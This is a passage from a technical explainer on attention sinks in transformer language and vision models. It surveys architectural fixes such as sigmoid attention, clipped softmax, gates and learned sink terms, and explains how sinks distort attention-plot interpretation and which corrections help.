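| Learned vector added to every output, no key | – | 17.5 | 3.73 | Yes |

In the three versions with an extra key, the sink moves instead of disappearing, and it forms in about four times as many heads. Removing the learned additions after training badly damages the model, much as dropping the first tokens does in the window experiment.

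In the last row, every head gets a learned constant whatever it attends to, yet first-token sinks stay almost as common as before. At least in small models, sinks seem to serve more to give heads somewhere to put attention than to supply a constant vector.

The GPT-2 model that Sun, Chen and colleagues trained corresponds to the third row, so we can't tell from it whether the extra key or the extra value removed the massive activations.

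Gu and colleagues also fixed the extra value at vectors of increasing length:

| Length of the fixed value | Sink rate on the extra key (%) | Sink rate on the first token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 25.9 |

As attending to the extra key adds more to a head's output, the heads return to the first token. The loss stays between 3.71 and 3.72 throughout, so the models perform about equally well with whichever sink adds less. The pattern was similar when the fixed value pointed in a second direction.

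### Weights that need not sum to 1

Sigmoid attention drops the sum-to-one rule altogether. Each weight depends only on its own score:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_{ij}}}$$

A head can now give every token a weight near 0, or several tokens a weight near 1. Gu and colleagues tested this function and two others with and without dividing the weights by their sum. To measure sinks in the undivided versions, they divided the weights by their sum afterwards.

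| Weight computed from the score | Divided by the sum in the model? | Sink rate (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (ordinary softmax) | Yes | 18.2 | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2 | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4 | 3.70 |
| ELU plus 1, another positive function | No | 0.8 | 3.69 |
| The score itself, which can be negative | No | 0 | 3.99 |

The two sigmoid rows are the cleanest test of the sum-to-one explanation because the models differ only in whether they divide the scores by their sum. Almost no heads have a sink without the division, but 30% do with it, even though a sigmoid replaces softmax's exponential.

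The result holds in models with 1 billion parameters, where sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45.1% to 2.5%. The loss was slightly higher, 3.10 instead of 3.07, which means perplexity was about 3% higher.

The models with sigmoid attention also had no massive activations, which seems to contradict *From Attention to Activation*. But Gu and colleagues compared the length of the first token's vector with the average length of the others, while *From Attention to Activation* looked at coordinates that are large at every position. A model could lose the first token's extra-long vector and still have a few coordinates that are large for all tokens. This fits the results for Softpick, another function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. Su and colleagues report that it cut the sink rate of a 340-million-parameter model to 0%, but the kurtosis only fell from 33,510 to 340.

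Other changes keep the softmax and cut off the small weights. Clipped softmax comes from *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), in which Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort of Qualcomm worked on BERT and vision models. It stretches the weights to a slightly wider range and clips the result:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\alpha_{ij} + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\ \gamma \le 0$$

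If $\zeta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is −0.1, any weight below about 0.09 becomes exactly 0. In the made-up head, the weights for "sat" change from 0.80, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.03 to 0.78, 0, 0.065 and 0. A head can now add nothing by spreading its attention evenly over 11 or more tokens, so it no longer needs a sink. Su and colleagues report that models trained this way had much smaller outliers, performed as well as before, and could store their activations in 8 bits without further work. Miller objected that a clipped weight has a gradient of zero, so training gets no signal about how to change it.

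A fixed cut-off also affects long texts more than short ones, because the average weight shrinks with length. Fu and colleagues, in *Attention Needs to Focus*, therefore divide the offset by the number of tokens $i$ that the attending token can see, and call the result Elastic-Softmax:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\alpha_{ij} + \frac{\tau}{i}\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and $\tau$ is a number each head learns. At $\tau = -1$, the formula subtracts exactly the even share, so a head that spreads its attention evenly adds nothing, whatever the sequence length.

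| Version | Attention on the first token (%) | Attention on other tokens (%) | Loss | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 5.5 | 94.5 | 2.62 | 45.5 |
| Offset not divided by $i$, $\tau$ starts at 0 | 1.7 | 15.1 | 2.75 | 43.8 |
| Offset divided by $i$, $\tau$ starts at 0 | 4.2 | 37.3 | 2.65 | 45.3 |
| Offset divided by $i$, $\tau$ starts at −1 | 0.2 | 40.2 | 2.64 | 45.7 |

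In the last version, the heads discard about 60% of their attention. This result depends heavily on the starting value of $\tau$. When $\tau$ starts at 0, the formula begins as an ordinary softmax, and the first token keeps most of its attention. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to a sink early in training, and that the sink is then hard to remove. If so, heads need an easy way to do nothing from the start of training, which might also explain why Xiao and colleagues' model kept relying on its first tokens.

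Elastic-Softmax doesn't clearly improve models. It is half of a design that also changes how the model encodes position. At 340 million parameters, the full design averaged 48.0 on the test suite, and the same design without Elastic-Softmax averaged 48.4.

### Gates

A gate lets a head scale down its whole output. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed gating alongside clipped softmax, and Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested it at scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. In the simplest form, each head has one learned vector $w$ and computes a number between 0 and 1 from the vector $x_i$ of the attending token:

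$$o_i = \sigma(x_i \cdot w) \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If the gate is 0.01, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its weights are.

Su and colleagues recount that Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants in language models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Placing the gate after the weighted sum worked best. It lowered the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. It also removed massive activations and reduced the training loss and its sudden spikes, which allowed higher learning rates.

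With gating, the attention weights still sum to 1, so that constraint alone doesn't cause sinks. Sinks form when the weights must sum to 1 and the head has no easier way to output almost nothing. The extra keys are further evidence, since the weights still sum to 1 but the first token no longer serves as the sink.

Miller objected that gates add millions of parameters. For a model shaped like Llama 2-7B, with 1,024 heads and vectors of 4,096 coordinates, one gate per head would add about 4 million parameters, or 0.06% of the total. A separate gate for every output coordinate, as in Bondarenko and colleagues' original form, would add over 500 million, or about 8%.

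Another design, *Value-State Gated Attention*, is harder to reconcile with the sum-to-one explanation. It gates each token's value before the weighted sum, using only that value, so a word's gated value is the same for every token that attends to it. The gate therefore can't turn a head off at one token and on at the next if both attend to the same word, and a head that acts only after a trigger would still need a sink. Yet Su and colleagues report that the design significantly reduces sinks in BERT, RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) and LLaMA-2-7B. Either few heads in these models depend on triggers, or the gate reduces sinks in some way the explanation doesn't cover.

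### The sink term in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models (Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) use a formula close to Miller's, but each head learns the size of the extra term instead of fixing it at 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{e^{b} + \sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

Here $b$ is a single learned number per head, the score of an imaginary token whose value vector is zero. Miller's version sets $b = 0$.

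Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, a different team from the one that proposed Elastic-Softmax, showed that this term is a gate. Write $S_i$ for the sum of the exponentials of the real tokens' scores. Multiplying and dividing by $S_i$ splits the output into two factors:

$$o_i = \frac{S_i}{S_i + e^{b}} \sum_j \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{S_i}\, v_j = \sigma(\ln S_i - b) \sum_j \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{S_i}\, v_j$$

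The sum on the right is what an ordinary softmax head would produce. The factor in front is a sigmoid, as in gated attention, but the head computes it from its scores instead of from a separate vector. An extra learned key works the same way, except that the key's score replaces $b$ and can differ between attending tokens.

They extend this to ordinary attention, where the gate is 1 minus the weight on the first token. This is exact only if the first token's value is zero. They report that setting it to zero reduces performance very little, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B rises steadily as this value shrinks, so the gate is an approximation for ordinary models.

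The formula also shows how the two kinds of gate differ. $S_i$ grows with the number of tokens, so if a head with a sink term is inactive in a short text, it becomes active in a long one unless its scores fall. An explicit gate has no built-in dependence on length. Because $b$ is the same for every attending token, a head with a sink term can become inactive at one token only by lowering all of that token's scores.

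Fu, Zeng and colleagues used the gates to measure how active each head is on average in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. In all three models, some heads were consistently active while many others had gates close to 0. So the inactive heads stay mostly inactive even when the sink on the first token is removed. This supports the sum-to-one explanation, because it suggests that many heads have little to add most of the time, and that the sink is one way for a head to add almost nothing.

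### Which released models use these designs?

Besides gpt-oss, two families of open models have a learned sink term: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, according to Su and colleagues, and DeepSeek-V4, according to Fu, Zeng and colleagues. Alibaba has used gated attention since Qwen3-Next, including in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. Llama 2, Llama 3 and the earlier Qwen2 and Qwen3 models use ordinary attention. Developers can't simply add a gate or a sink term to a finished model, because the model has to learn the new parameters during training.

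Park and colleagues' measurements fit this division. First-token sinks were rare in Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-20B but common in Qwen3-4B, although gpt-oss-20B's short attention windows also lower its sink rate.

DeepSeek-V4 is the exception. Fu, Zeng and colleagues report that the first token still gets a substantial share of the spare attention despite the sink term. They don't explain why. One possibility is that $b$ is the same for every attending token, while the first token's score can vary, so a head that needs to be silent at some tokens and active at others might still rely on the first token. If so, an extra learned key should remove the remaining sink.

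Papers also disagree somewhat about gpt-oss. *Attention Needs to Focus* reports that it keeps its sink even when the input is one word repeated, and attributes this to the learned sink terms. Fu, Zeng and colleagues used samples of 2,000 tokens and found no first-token sink in models with a sink term. Text length could explain the difference, since a short text raises the first token's share of attention in any model with a causal mask.

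### Does losing the sink make a model better?

Fu, Zeng and colleagues trained models of three sizes on educational web text, with ordinary attention, a sink term or a gate. The first three columns of numbers give average accuracy on ten tests, in percent. The last is for ordinary attention with an extra training loss that pushes the heads in each layer to be equally active on average.

| Parameters | Ordinary | Sink term | Gate | Ordinary, with the extra loss |
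|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.5 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 40.8 |
| 1 billion | 42.6 | 43.3 | 42.7 | 43.4 |
| 2 billion | 45.5 | 46.4 | 46.3 | 46.8 |

They write that the sink term and the gate consistently beat ordinary attention and the gate is best. The averages support the first claim, but the gains are less than one point and partly depend on a single test. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model scored 47% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing, while the model with the sink term scored 58%. On the other nine tests, the ordinary model was slightly ahead of both alternatives. The second claim holds at every size when all three designs use the extra loss. Without that loss, the gate is best only at 0.6 billion parameters, and the sink term is ahead at the two larger sizes.

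At every size, the ordinary model trained with the extra loss did better than the other two designs trained without it. That loss doesn't give the heads a new way to attend to nothing or directly penalise attention to the first token. So at least some of the improvement available to these models comes from using their heads more evenly, which a model can do while keeping its sinks.

A gate might also help for a reason unrelated to sinks. For fixed attention weights, a head's output is a linear function of the tokens' vectors, because $W_O W_V$ is a single matrix. Its rank is low, at most 128 in a Llama 2-7B head, so the head can pass on only a limited part of each vector. Multiplying the output by a gate makes the function non-linear and lets the head compute things it couldn't before. Su and colleagues say that Qiu and colleagues designed their gate partly to add this non-linearity, and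 that gating the values instead of the output also improved perplexity.

The comparison with the sink term is some evidence that non-linearity is not the main cause. The sink term adds only one number per head and no separate function of the attending token's vector, but its gains match or exceed the gate's in two of the three sizes and are almost as large in the third. The differences are small enough that another training run could reverse the order.

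Fu, Zeng and colleagues propose a third reason, based on the geometry of queries and keys. In ordinary models, most queries have to point near the sink's key, and the other keys have to stay away from it, which leaves less room for distinguishing between words. In their two-dimensional plots of a few models, queries and keys are more spread out in models with a sink term or a gate. The plots don't show that the extra spread makes the models better at finding relevant tokens.

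A gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1.5 would help separate these reasons. It would be non-linear but could never silence a head, so the model should still form sinks. If this model improved as much as one with an ordinary gate, the ordinary gate's gain would come from its non-linearity. If it didn't improve at all, that gain would more likely come from letting heads stay silent without a sink.

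## How do sinks mislead someone reading an attention plot?

Attention plots for Llama 3, Qwen3 and BERT, which all use ordinary attention, are full of stripes. Ran-Milo and colleagues list sinks' dominance of attention maps as a practical drawback, along with lower accuracy and trouble with compression. Each mistake below comes from an assumption about attention weights that would be reasonable if heads had no sinks.

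### Taking the dark token for the important one

A dark column can mark a token that adds little to the head's output. The weight only sets how much of a token's value vector the head takes, and a sink's value vector is usually short. Readers can easily mistake such a token for an important one. This mistake is serious with vision-language models, which answer questions about images, because many tools treat their attention as a record of which parts of the image the model used.

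Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied ten vision-language models on V*, a set of questions about small details in large images, with a box around the object each question is about. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and got at least 100 times an even share of the attention on the image. In seven of the models, these sinks got between a quarter and four fifths of that attention.

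The image sinks' keys pointed in almost the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text token that gets the most attention from the question. The researchers reduced the component of each image sink's key in that direction to the median for image tokens, and did not change the queries or values. The table covers the four models that have image sinks and let every layer attend to the whole prompt.

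| Model | Text sink's share of the question's attention | Images where the most-attended image token is on the object | Answers that agree with the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% | 97% |

The attention on the image sinks moved to the text sink. The object gained none, and it ranked first more often only because the image sinks no longer outranked it. Accuracy changed by at most three points, even though the map looked completely different.

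Zhang, Martin and colleagues also report that the sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first range counts only attention on the image. The unchanged answers are better evidence that the models hardly used the sinks.

The raw map misled a tool the researchers gave each model, which zoomed in on the most-attended region when the model became uncertain. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object in 78% of cases with the raw map and in 10% with the edited one. Over 28 combinations of model and test set, zooming raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average with the raw map and 4.1 with the edited one.

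Comparing models is risky for the same reason. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and image sinks receive 2% of the image's attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. A reader comparing their attention maps could mistakenly conclude that the newer model attends to the wrong part of the picture.

Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers use sliding-window attention, and the question tokens are often too far from the text sink to attend to it, so a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These tokens have values of ordinary size, and editing their keys changed the model's output much more. The dark tokens do affect the answer here, but they still don't mark the object.

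"Important" can also mean that the model can't do without the token. Many models fail when they lose their sinks, but a dark column is poor evidence of how much a model depends on the huge activation values behind it. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set these massive activations to zero in a range of models, with [BOS] in the input. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.1 to nearly 9,000 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 6.1 to 6.2 in Microsoft's Phi-4. They found no clear indicator of which models would fail.

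These results also bear on a dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that it often doesn't. In Clark and colleagues' summary of their argument, the weights frequently disagree with other measures of importance, and large changes to them can leave predictions the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that weights altered for a single prediction may be ones the model would never learn. Jain and Wallace's point clearly holds for sinks, since a large share of the image's attention can move from one sink to another without changing the answer. But both sinks have short value vectors pointing in a similar direction, so this result is only weak evidence about attention to ordinary tokens.

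Clark and colleagues defend their method on different grounds. They use attention to find out what a model has learned, such as a grammatical relation, and a head can learn such a relation without using it in every prediction.

### Taking the dark token for a summary

The stripe in the heatmap is the sink's column, so it shows how much other tokens attend to the sink, but not whether they read a summary of the sentence there. The sink has to gather a summary before other tokens can read it, and any gathering appears in the sink's row.

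In a GPT-style model, a [BOS] at the front of the input normally can't contain anything about the text, because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Its row in the attention plot therefore has all its weight on [BOS]. *BOS Summary* describes a method that changes this by relaxing the mask for the [BOS] row while the model processes the prompt, leaving all the other rows causal.

In BERT, [SEP] is unlikely to hold a summary of the sentence, since its row shows attention almost only to the two [SEP]s. [CLS] is harder to judge, because researchers typically treat its vector as a representation of the whole sentence, according to *A Primer in BERTology*. But the stripe on [CLS] is strongest in the early layers, while its own attention is unusually broad only in the last layer. No later head can read what it gathers there. [CLS] could still hold a rougher summary in earlier layers, since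 its attention in most layers is about as broad as other tokens'.

### Missing the faint cells

If the darkest colour in a heatmap stands for the largest weight, a sink makes the other cells look pale. Suppose a head gives [BOS] 0.95 of a token's attention, a verb 0.04 and the other words 0.01 in total. The verb's cell is nearly white, so the head seems to attend only to [BOS], but the verb gets 80% of the attention that doesn't go to [BOS].

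Sinks can make heads look like redundant copies when they may not be. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) uses an early viewer to display 36 GPT-2 heads as thumbnails for the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy". Many of them show only attention to the first token. The paper suggests that each of these heads responds to some property of language that this text lacks. It proposes giving models a dedicated null position, to separate this attention from real attention to the first word. The learned sink terms in later models do something similar.

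Some well-known plots leave out the sink. Clark and colleagues' head 9-6 links prepositions to their objects with 76.3% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for always choosing the word at a fixed distance. Their figure omits this head's attention to [SEP] "for clarity". Someone who plots the same head with [SEP] included will probably see extra lines and may suspect a bug in their code.

The accuracy is also easy to misread, because Clark and colleagues ignored [SEP] and [CLS] when they scored heads. A score of 76.3% means that the object got more attention than any other word in 76.3% of cases, which could happen even if [SEP] got most of the total. Counting [SEP] and [CLS] hardly changes the score for most heads, which suggests that they do prefer the right word to [SEP] at the tokens they specialise in. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) shows GPT-2 heads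 that pick out list items, verbs and acronyms, and addresses the problem by noting in the caption that attention to the first token is probably null attention.

Other studies drop special tokens from their analysis. *A Primer in BERTology* objects that conclusions based only on attention between words aren't justified if the special tokens matter when the model runs.

One line of work revised conclusions drawn from raw plots by removing the weights that can't affect the output. In BERT, a value has 64 components, so in a text of more than 64 tokens, different sets of weights can produce exactly the same output. With the weights in a matrix $A$ and the values in $V$, the weights split into two parts:

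$$AV = (A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp})\,V = A^{\perp} V$$

Multiplying $A^{\parallel}$ by the values always gives zero. The remainder, $A^{\perp}$, is the effective attention. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) computed it for one head in layer 4 of BERT on one passage, and the attention on [CLS] and [SEP] vanished.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, repeated the analysis on five language tasks, using the five classes of attention map from Kovaleva and colleagues. In four tasks, the share of maps with plain vertical stripes fell by more than half. On STS-B, a test of sentence similarity, it fell from 35.5% to 13.6%, while the share of maps with attention inside one sentence rose from 4.0% to 36.0%. On SST-2, a sentiment test, the stripes hardly changed. (The raw percentages for two of the tasks are identical in four of the five classes,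 which may be a copying error.)

In one example, the raw plot highlights [SEP], while the effective attention highlights each mention of "antibiotics", the noun that "new" describes. A reader of the raw plot would have missed the link between the two words. But the stripe on [CLS] remained in the effective attention in all five tasks, unlike in the single example from 2019. Kobayashi and colleagues had found small contributions from both [CLS] and [SEP], so the two ways of handling sinks give different results for [CLS].

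### Averaging over heads

Averaging a layer's heads can hide the ones that are active on a given text. Suppose 30 of 32 heads are dormant and give [BOS] 0.90 of their attention, while the other two give a relevant word 0.60 and [BOS] 0.10. In the average, [BOS] gets 0.85 and the relevant word about 0.04, so the layer seems inactive on this text.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) studies vectors that researchers insert into a model to make it perform a task, and identifies the key heads that use them. On a prompt from SST-2, attention averaged over these heads has a fairly weak sink and more weight on the final positions. Attention averaged over an equal number of randomly chosen heads has a strong sink on the first token. An average over the whole model would be closer to the second plot, although the first is the one that shows how the model uses the vector.

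The problem gets worse in attention rollout, which estimates how much each input token influences the final layer. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, mixes in an equal part of each token's own vector to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. *GMAR* (2025), which weights the heads by their importance, argues that rollout dilutes the informative heads by treating all heads equally.

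In a GPT-style model, the first token attends only to itself, so influence that rollout assigns to it never leaves. If the average head gives it a share $s$ in every layer, the fraction left for all the other tokens after $L$ layers is

$$\left(1 - \frac{s}{2}\right)^{L}$$

In Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the average weight on the first token, [BOS], is 0.59. If every layer gave it that share, rollout would assign about 0.001% to the rest of the text. A reader could wrongly conclude that the prediction depends almost entirely on [BOS], which is the same whatever the text contains.

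Averaging a head's attention over the whole prompt causes a similar mistake. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traces the heads that a language model uses for addition problems whose answers are off by one. Many of these heads attend to [BOS], but mostly at positions that don't matter to the task. Their averages could therefore make them look dormant even though the task depends on them.

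### Ranking tokens by weight

The first token will often top a list of the most-attended tokens, so a reader can mistake it for the most relevant one. According to Su and colleagues, the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

Mudarisov and colleagues measured how well the top-weighted tokens form a group of their own. For one head and the last token of a text, they took the $N$ tokens with the largest weights, and added up their contributions $\alpha_j v_j$ to get a sum $s_N$. Then they checked whether the selected tokens' contributions lie closer to $s_N$ than those of the other tokens. Their score combines two quantities:

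- the share of selected tokens among all tokens at least as close to $s_N$ as the farthest selected one
- the share of selected tokens that are closer to $s_N$ than the nearest unselected one

The score is 1 if the two groups separate perfectly. In LLaMA-3.2-1B with $N = 16$, including the sink in the selection lowers the score from about 0.6 to 0.15. Mudarisov and colleagues report a typical reduction of about a factor of two across five models, so this example is more extreme than most. The gap is widest when $N$ is between 8 and 32, a common range for methods that keep only the top-weighted tokens. The researchers call it a "category error" to treat top weights as a single kind of relevance signal.

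Part of the drop may come from how the score is computed. The farthest selected token sets the radius in the first quantity, so one outlier can change the score a lot. The score also measures geometry, and Mudarisov and colleagues caution against reading it as a measure of relevance. But it shows that the sink's contribution differs from those of the tokens ranked next to it. The scores stay below 1 even without the sink, so weight is an imperfect guide to the other tokens too.

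### Scoring heads by entropy or similarity

A sink can give a head low entropy, meaning that its attention is concentrated on a few tokens, even if the head hasn't specialised. *Opening the Black Box* (2023), a study of a 12-layer model, interprets low entropy as a sign of specialisation and of greater certainty about which parts of the input matter. The lowest values are mostly in layers 6 to 11. In BERT, which also has 12 layers, [SEP] dominates at about the same depth, so a similar sink could explain the low entropy.

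Entropy depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on which tokens have them. A head that gives [SEP] 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over 100 words has an entropy of 0.43 nats, and so does a head that gives a verb 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over 100 other tokens. Leaving out [SEP] and rescaling the remaining weights raises the first head's entropy to 4.6 nats, the highest possible for 100 words. The same head can therefore look very focused or completely unfocused, depending on whether the researcher includes the sink.

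For GPT-2, Vig and Belinkov removed the first token's weight and rescaled the others before computing entropy. They also skipped tokens that gave the first token over 90% of their attention, because the small remainder would have had too much influence. Clark and colleagues describe no such step for BERT, so the two studies' entropies aren't comparable.

The sink alone can also change the entropy. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (2024) deals with models that process a long context as separate pieces in parallel. Each piece gets its own sink, a pattern that did not occur in training. Adding shared sink tokens to the pieces lowered the entropy, although the words of the context stayed the same.

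A shared sink makes different heads look alike in similarity scores. Suppose two heads each give [SEP] 0.90 of their attention, and one gives the rest to a verb while the other gives it to a noun. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is only 10% of its maximum, even though the heads attend to entirely different words apart from [SEP].

Clark and colleagues compared BERT's heads with this measure and were a bit surprised to find that heads in the same layer tended to be similar. They suggest that this redundancy may come from attention dropout, which randomly sets some attention weights to zero during training. A shared sink could also cause it, since heads in the same layer tend to favour the same special token. Repeating the comparison without special tokens would help to separate the two explanations.

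### Comparing plots with and without [BOS]

Attention plots of the same sentence in the same model can look very different depending on whether the input includes [BOS]. Mistral-7B-v0.3 loses nearly all its sinks without the token, so someone who forgot to include it could conclude that the model has almost none.

In models that form sinks with or without [BOS], leaving it out puts the dark stripe on a real word. If the text starts with "Paris", the column for "Paris" turns dark, which makes the word look important. Adding [BOS] in front moves most of that attention to [BOS]. The same misreading can happen when comparing Llama, which has a [BOS] token, with Qwen2, which doesn't.

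Owen and colleagues point out that earlier work on massive activations left out [BOS] by default, although inputs to most models normally include it. They ran every model with and without [BOS] and found that it matters in Google's Gemma models, by an amount that varies with the generation and size. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* defines its [BOS] sink score as the attention on the first position, so without [BOS] the formula would score an ordinary word, despite its name.

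### What a stripe does show

A dark column does limit how much the head can take from the other tokens. If token $i$ gives the sink $s$ a weight of $\alpha_{is}$, the other contributions together can't be longer than

$$(1 - \alpha_{is}) \, \max_{j \neq s} \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

When a head puts a weight of 0.95 on the sink, the other tokens together add a vector at most one-twentieth as long as the longest value vector among them. This holds for any head with softmax weights, whatever the sink is for.

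The column in an attention plot doesn't show what the sink adds. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* found two kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, that produce the same kind of column. In the early and middle layers, most sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, which fits the idea that attending to a sink is a no-op. In deeper layers, one group of sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token, which the paper calls a broadcast.

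It then tested the difference by changing the sinks in pretrained vision transformers. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero had little effect on the final image vectors, but removing the attention to it disrupted them. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution did change the final vectors. Swapping in the value of another sink changed them much less than swapping in an ordinary value, so the broadcast may be fairly similar from one sink to the next. These are image models, and the proportions could differ in language models.

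The rows where the stripe fades are often more informative than the stripe itself. When a head that is dormant at most tokens attends strongly to the text, it must put less weight on the sink, so a gap in the stripe marks a token where the head may be active, such as an apostrophe for the Gemma 7B head. A stripe without gaps suggests only that the head is dormant on the text in the plot.

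## Which corrections to an attention plot work?

A sink's stripe can make the faint cells that matter hard to see, so researchers correct attention plots in several ways. Some corrections hide the sink, some scale each cell by the size of the vector it weights, and some add the parts of the layer that an attention plot leaves out. These corrections measure different things, and none of them measures whether the model's prediction depends on the head. Testing that requires changing the head's output and running the model again.

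### Hiding the sink column

The simplest correction drops the sink's column and divides the remaining weights in each row by their sum. In the made-up head on "[BOS] The cat sat", the row for "sat" has weights 0.80, 0.02, 0.15 and 0.03. Without [BOS] they become 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15, which makes the link to "cat" easy to see.

A second head, B, could have the weights 0.98, 0.002, 0.015 and 0.003. Removing [BOS] and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15, the same corrected row as for the first head, A. But head A gives 20% of its attention to the text, and head B gives 2%.

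A head's output splits into $s\,c$ from the sink and $(1-s)\,r_i$ from the other tokens. The corrected plot shows only the weights used to compute $r_i$, so it loses the factor $1-s$. Cunningham and Muça Cirone use the same split and found that the length of the text's part of the output is roughly proportional to $1-s$ in most heads, with a median $R^2$ above 0.7 in most layers. The hidden share is therefore a useful guide to how much a head takes from the text, and a plot without the sink should print it beside each row. The labels "0.80 hidden" and "0.98 hidden" would distinguish head A from head B.

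Rescaling also raises a head's entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy is 1.21 nats with the first token (equivalent to an even split over about 3 tokens) and 2.61 nats without it (about 14 tokens).

Hiding the first column is not enough in a model with several sinks, because rescaling makes the remaining sinks darker. Like Wong and colleagues, Cunningham and Muça Cirone looked for sinks by comparing each token's vector with that of [BOS], and counted any token with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as a sink.

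### Scaling by the value vector

A value-weighted plot multiplies each attention weight by the length of the attended token's value vector. A plot of contribution norms uses the length after the output matrix, $\lVert W_O v_j \rVert$, which is closer to what the head adds to the residual stream. With the invented lengths from before (0.1 for [BOS], 1 for "The", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "sat"), the norms distinguish the two heads:

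| Row for "sat" | [BOS] | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, weights | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Head A, contribution norms | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Head B, weights | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| Head B, contribution norms | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

"cat" contributes the most in head A. In head B it contributes a tenth as much, and less than [BOS]. You can see this difference between the heads only if both plots use the same colour scale. If the software sets the darkest colour separately for each head, or divides each row by its sum, it hides the difference again.

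Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether norms give better readings than weights by using attention to match words between languages. They trained a German-to-English translation model with five random seeds. After combining the heads of a layer, they matched each English word to a German word, once by the largest attention weight and once by the largest contribution norm. They scored the matches against a reference set of correct pairs by alignment error rate, where lower is better and 0 is perfect.

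When the model produces an English word, it has just read the previous one, so its attention could relate to either. Kobayashi and colleagues scored both possibilities:

| English word that the attention should match | Layers | Error with weights | Error with norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word just read | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| The word just read | Average of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| The word about to come | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
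| The word about to come | Average of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |

Norms are better in every row. The proposed explanation is that the marker at the end of the German sentence is a sink, which tends to get heavy attention but has a short vector. With norms, the best layer also beats fast_align (28.4), a word-alignment program, but not the older GIZA++ (21.0).

The advantage is modest, though. In the first row, the error with weights has a standard deviation of 3.7 across seeds, not much smaller than the gap of 4.8. Picking the best layer also requires the correct answers. For the word just read, the layer with the largest average norm was the best, so a reader could have found it without them. For the word about to come, choosing the layer with the largest average norm gave an error of 83.0. A large norm therefore shows that a layer contributes a lot, but not that its contribution is the one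 the reader is looking for.

Norms also don't measure direction. If two tokens contribute opposite vectors of length 1, the vectors cancel and the head adds nothing, but both cells look dark. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B the cosine between a token's vector and the output averages only about 0.01, so tokens oppose the output about as often as they support it. A sink can cancel part of the other tokens' contribution.

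### Contribution weights

To include direction, Cunningham and Muça Cirone measure how far each token's contribution extends along the head's output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot \alpha_{ij} W_O v_j}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert W_O v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, W_O v_j)$$

They call these numbers contribution weights. The weights in each row add up to 1 because the contributions add up to $o_i$. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative, which means the token's contribution points against the output.

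Suppose that in both made-up heads the vectors for "cat" and "sat" point the same way, the vector for [BOS] points the opposite way, and the vector for "The" is at right angles to them. The contribution weights for "sat" are then:

| Attended token | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| [BOS] | −0.20 | 1.96 |
| The | 0.00 | 0.00 |
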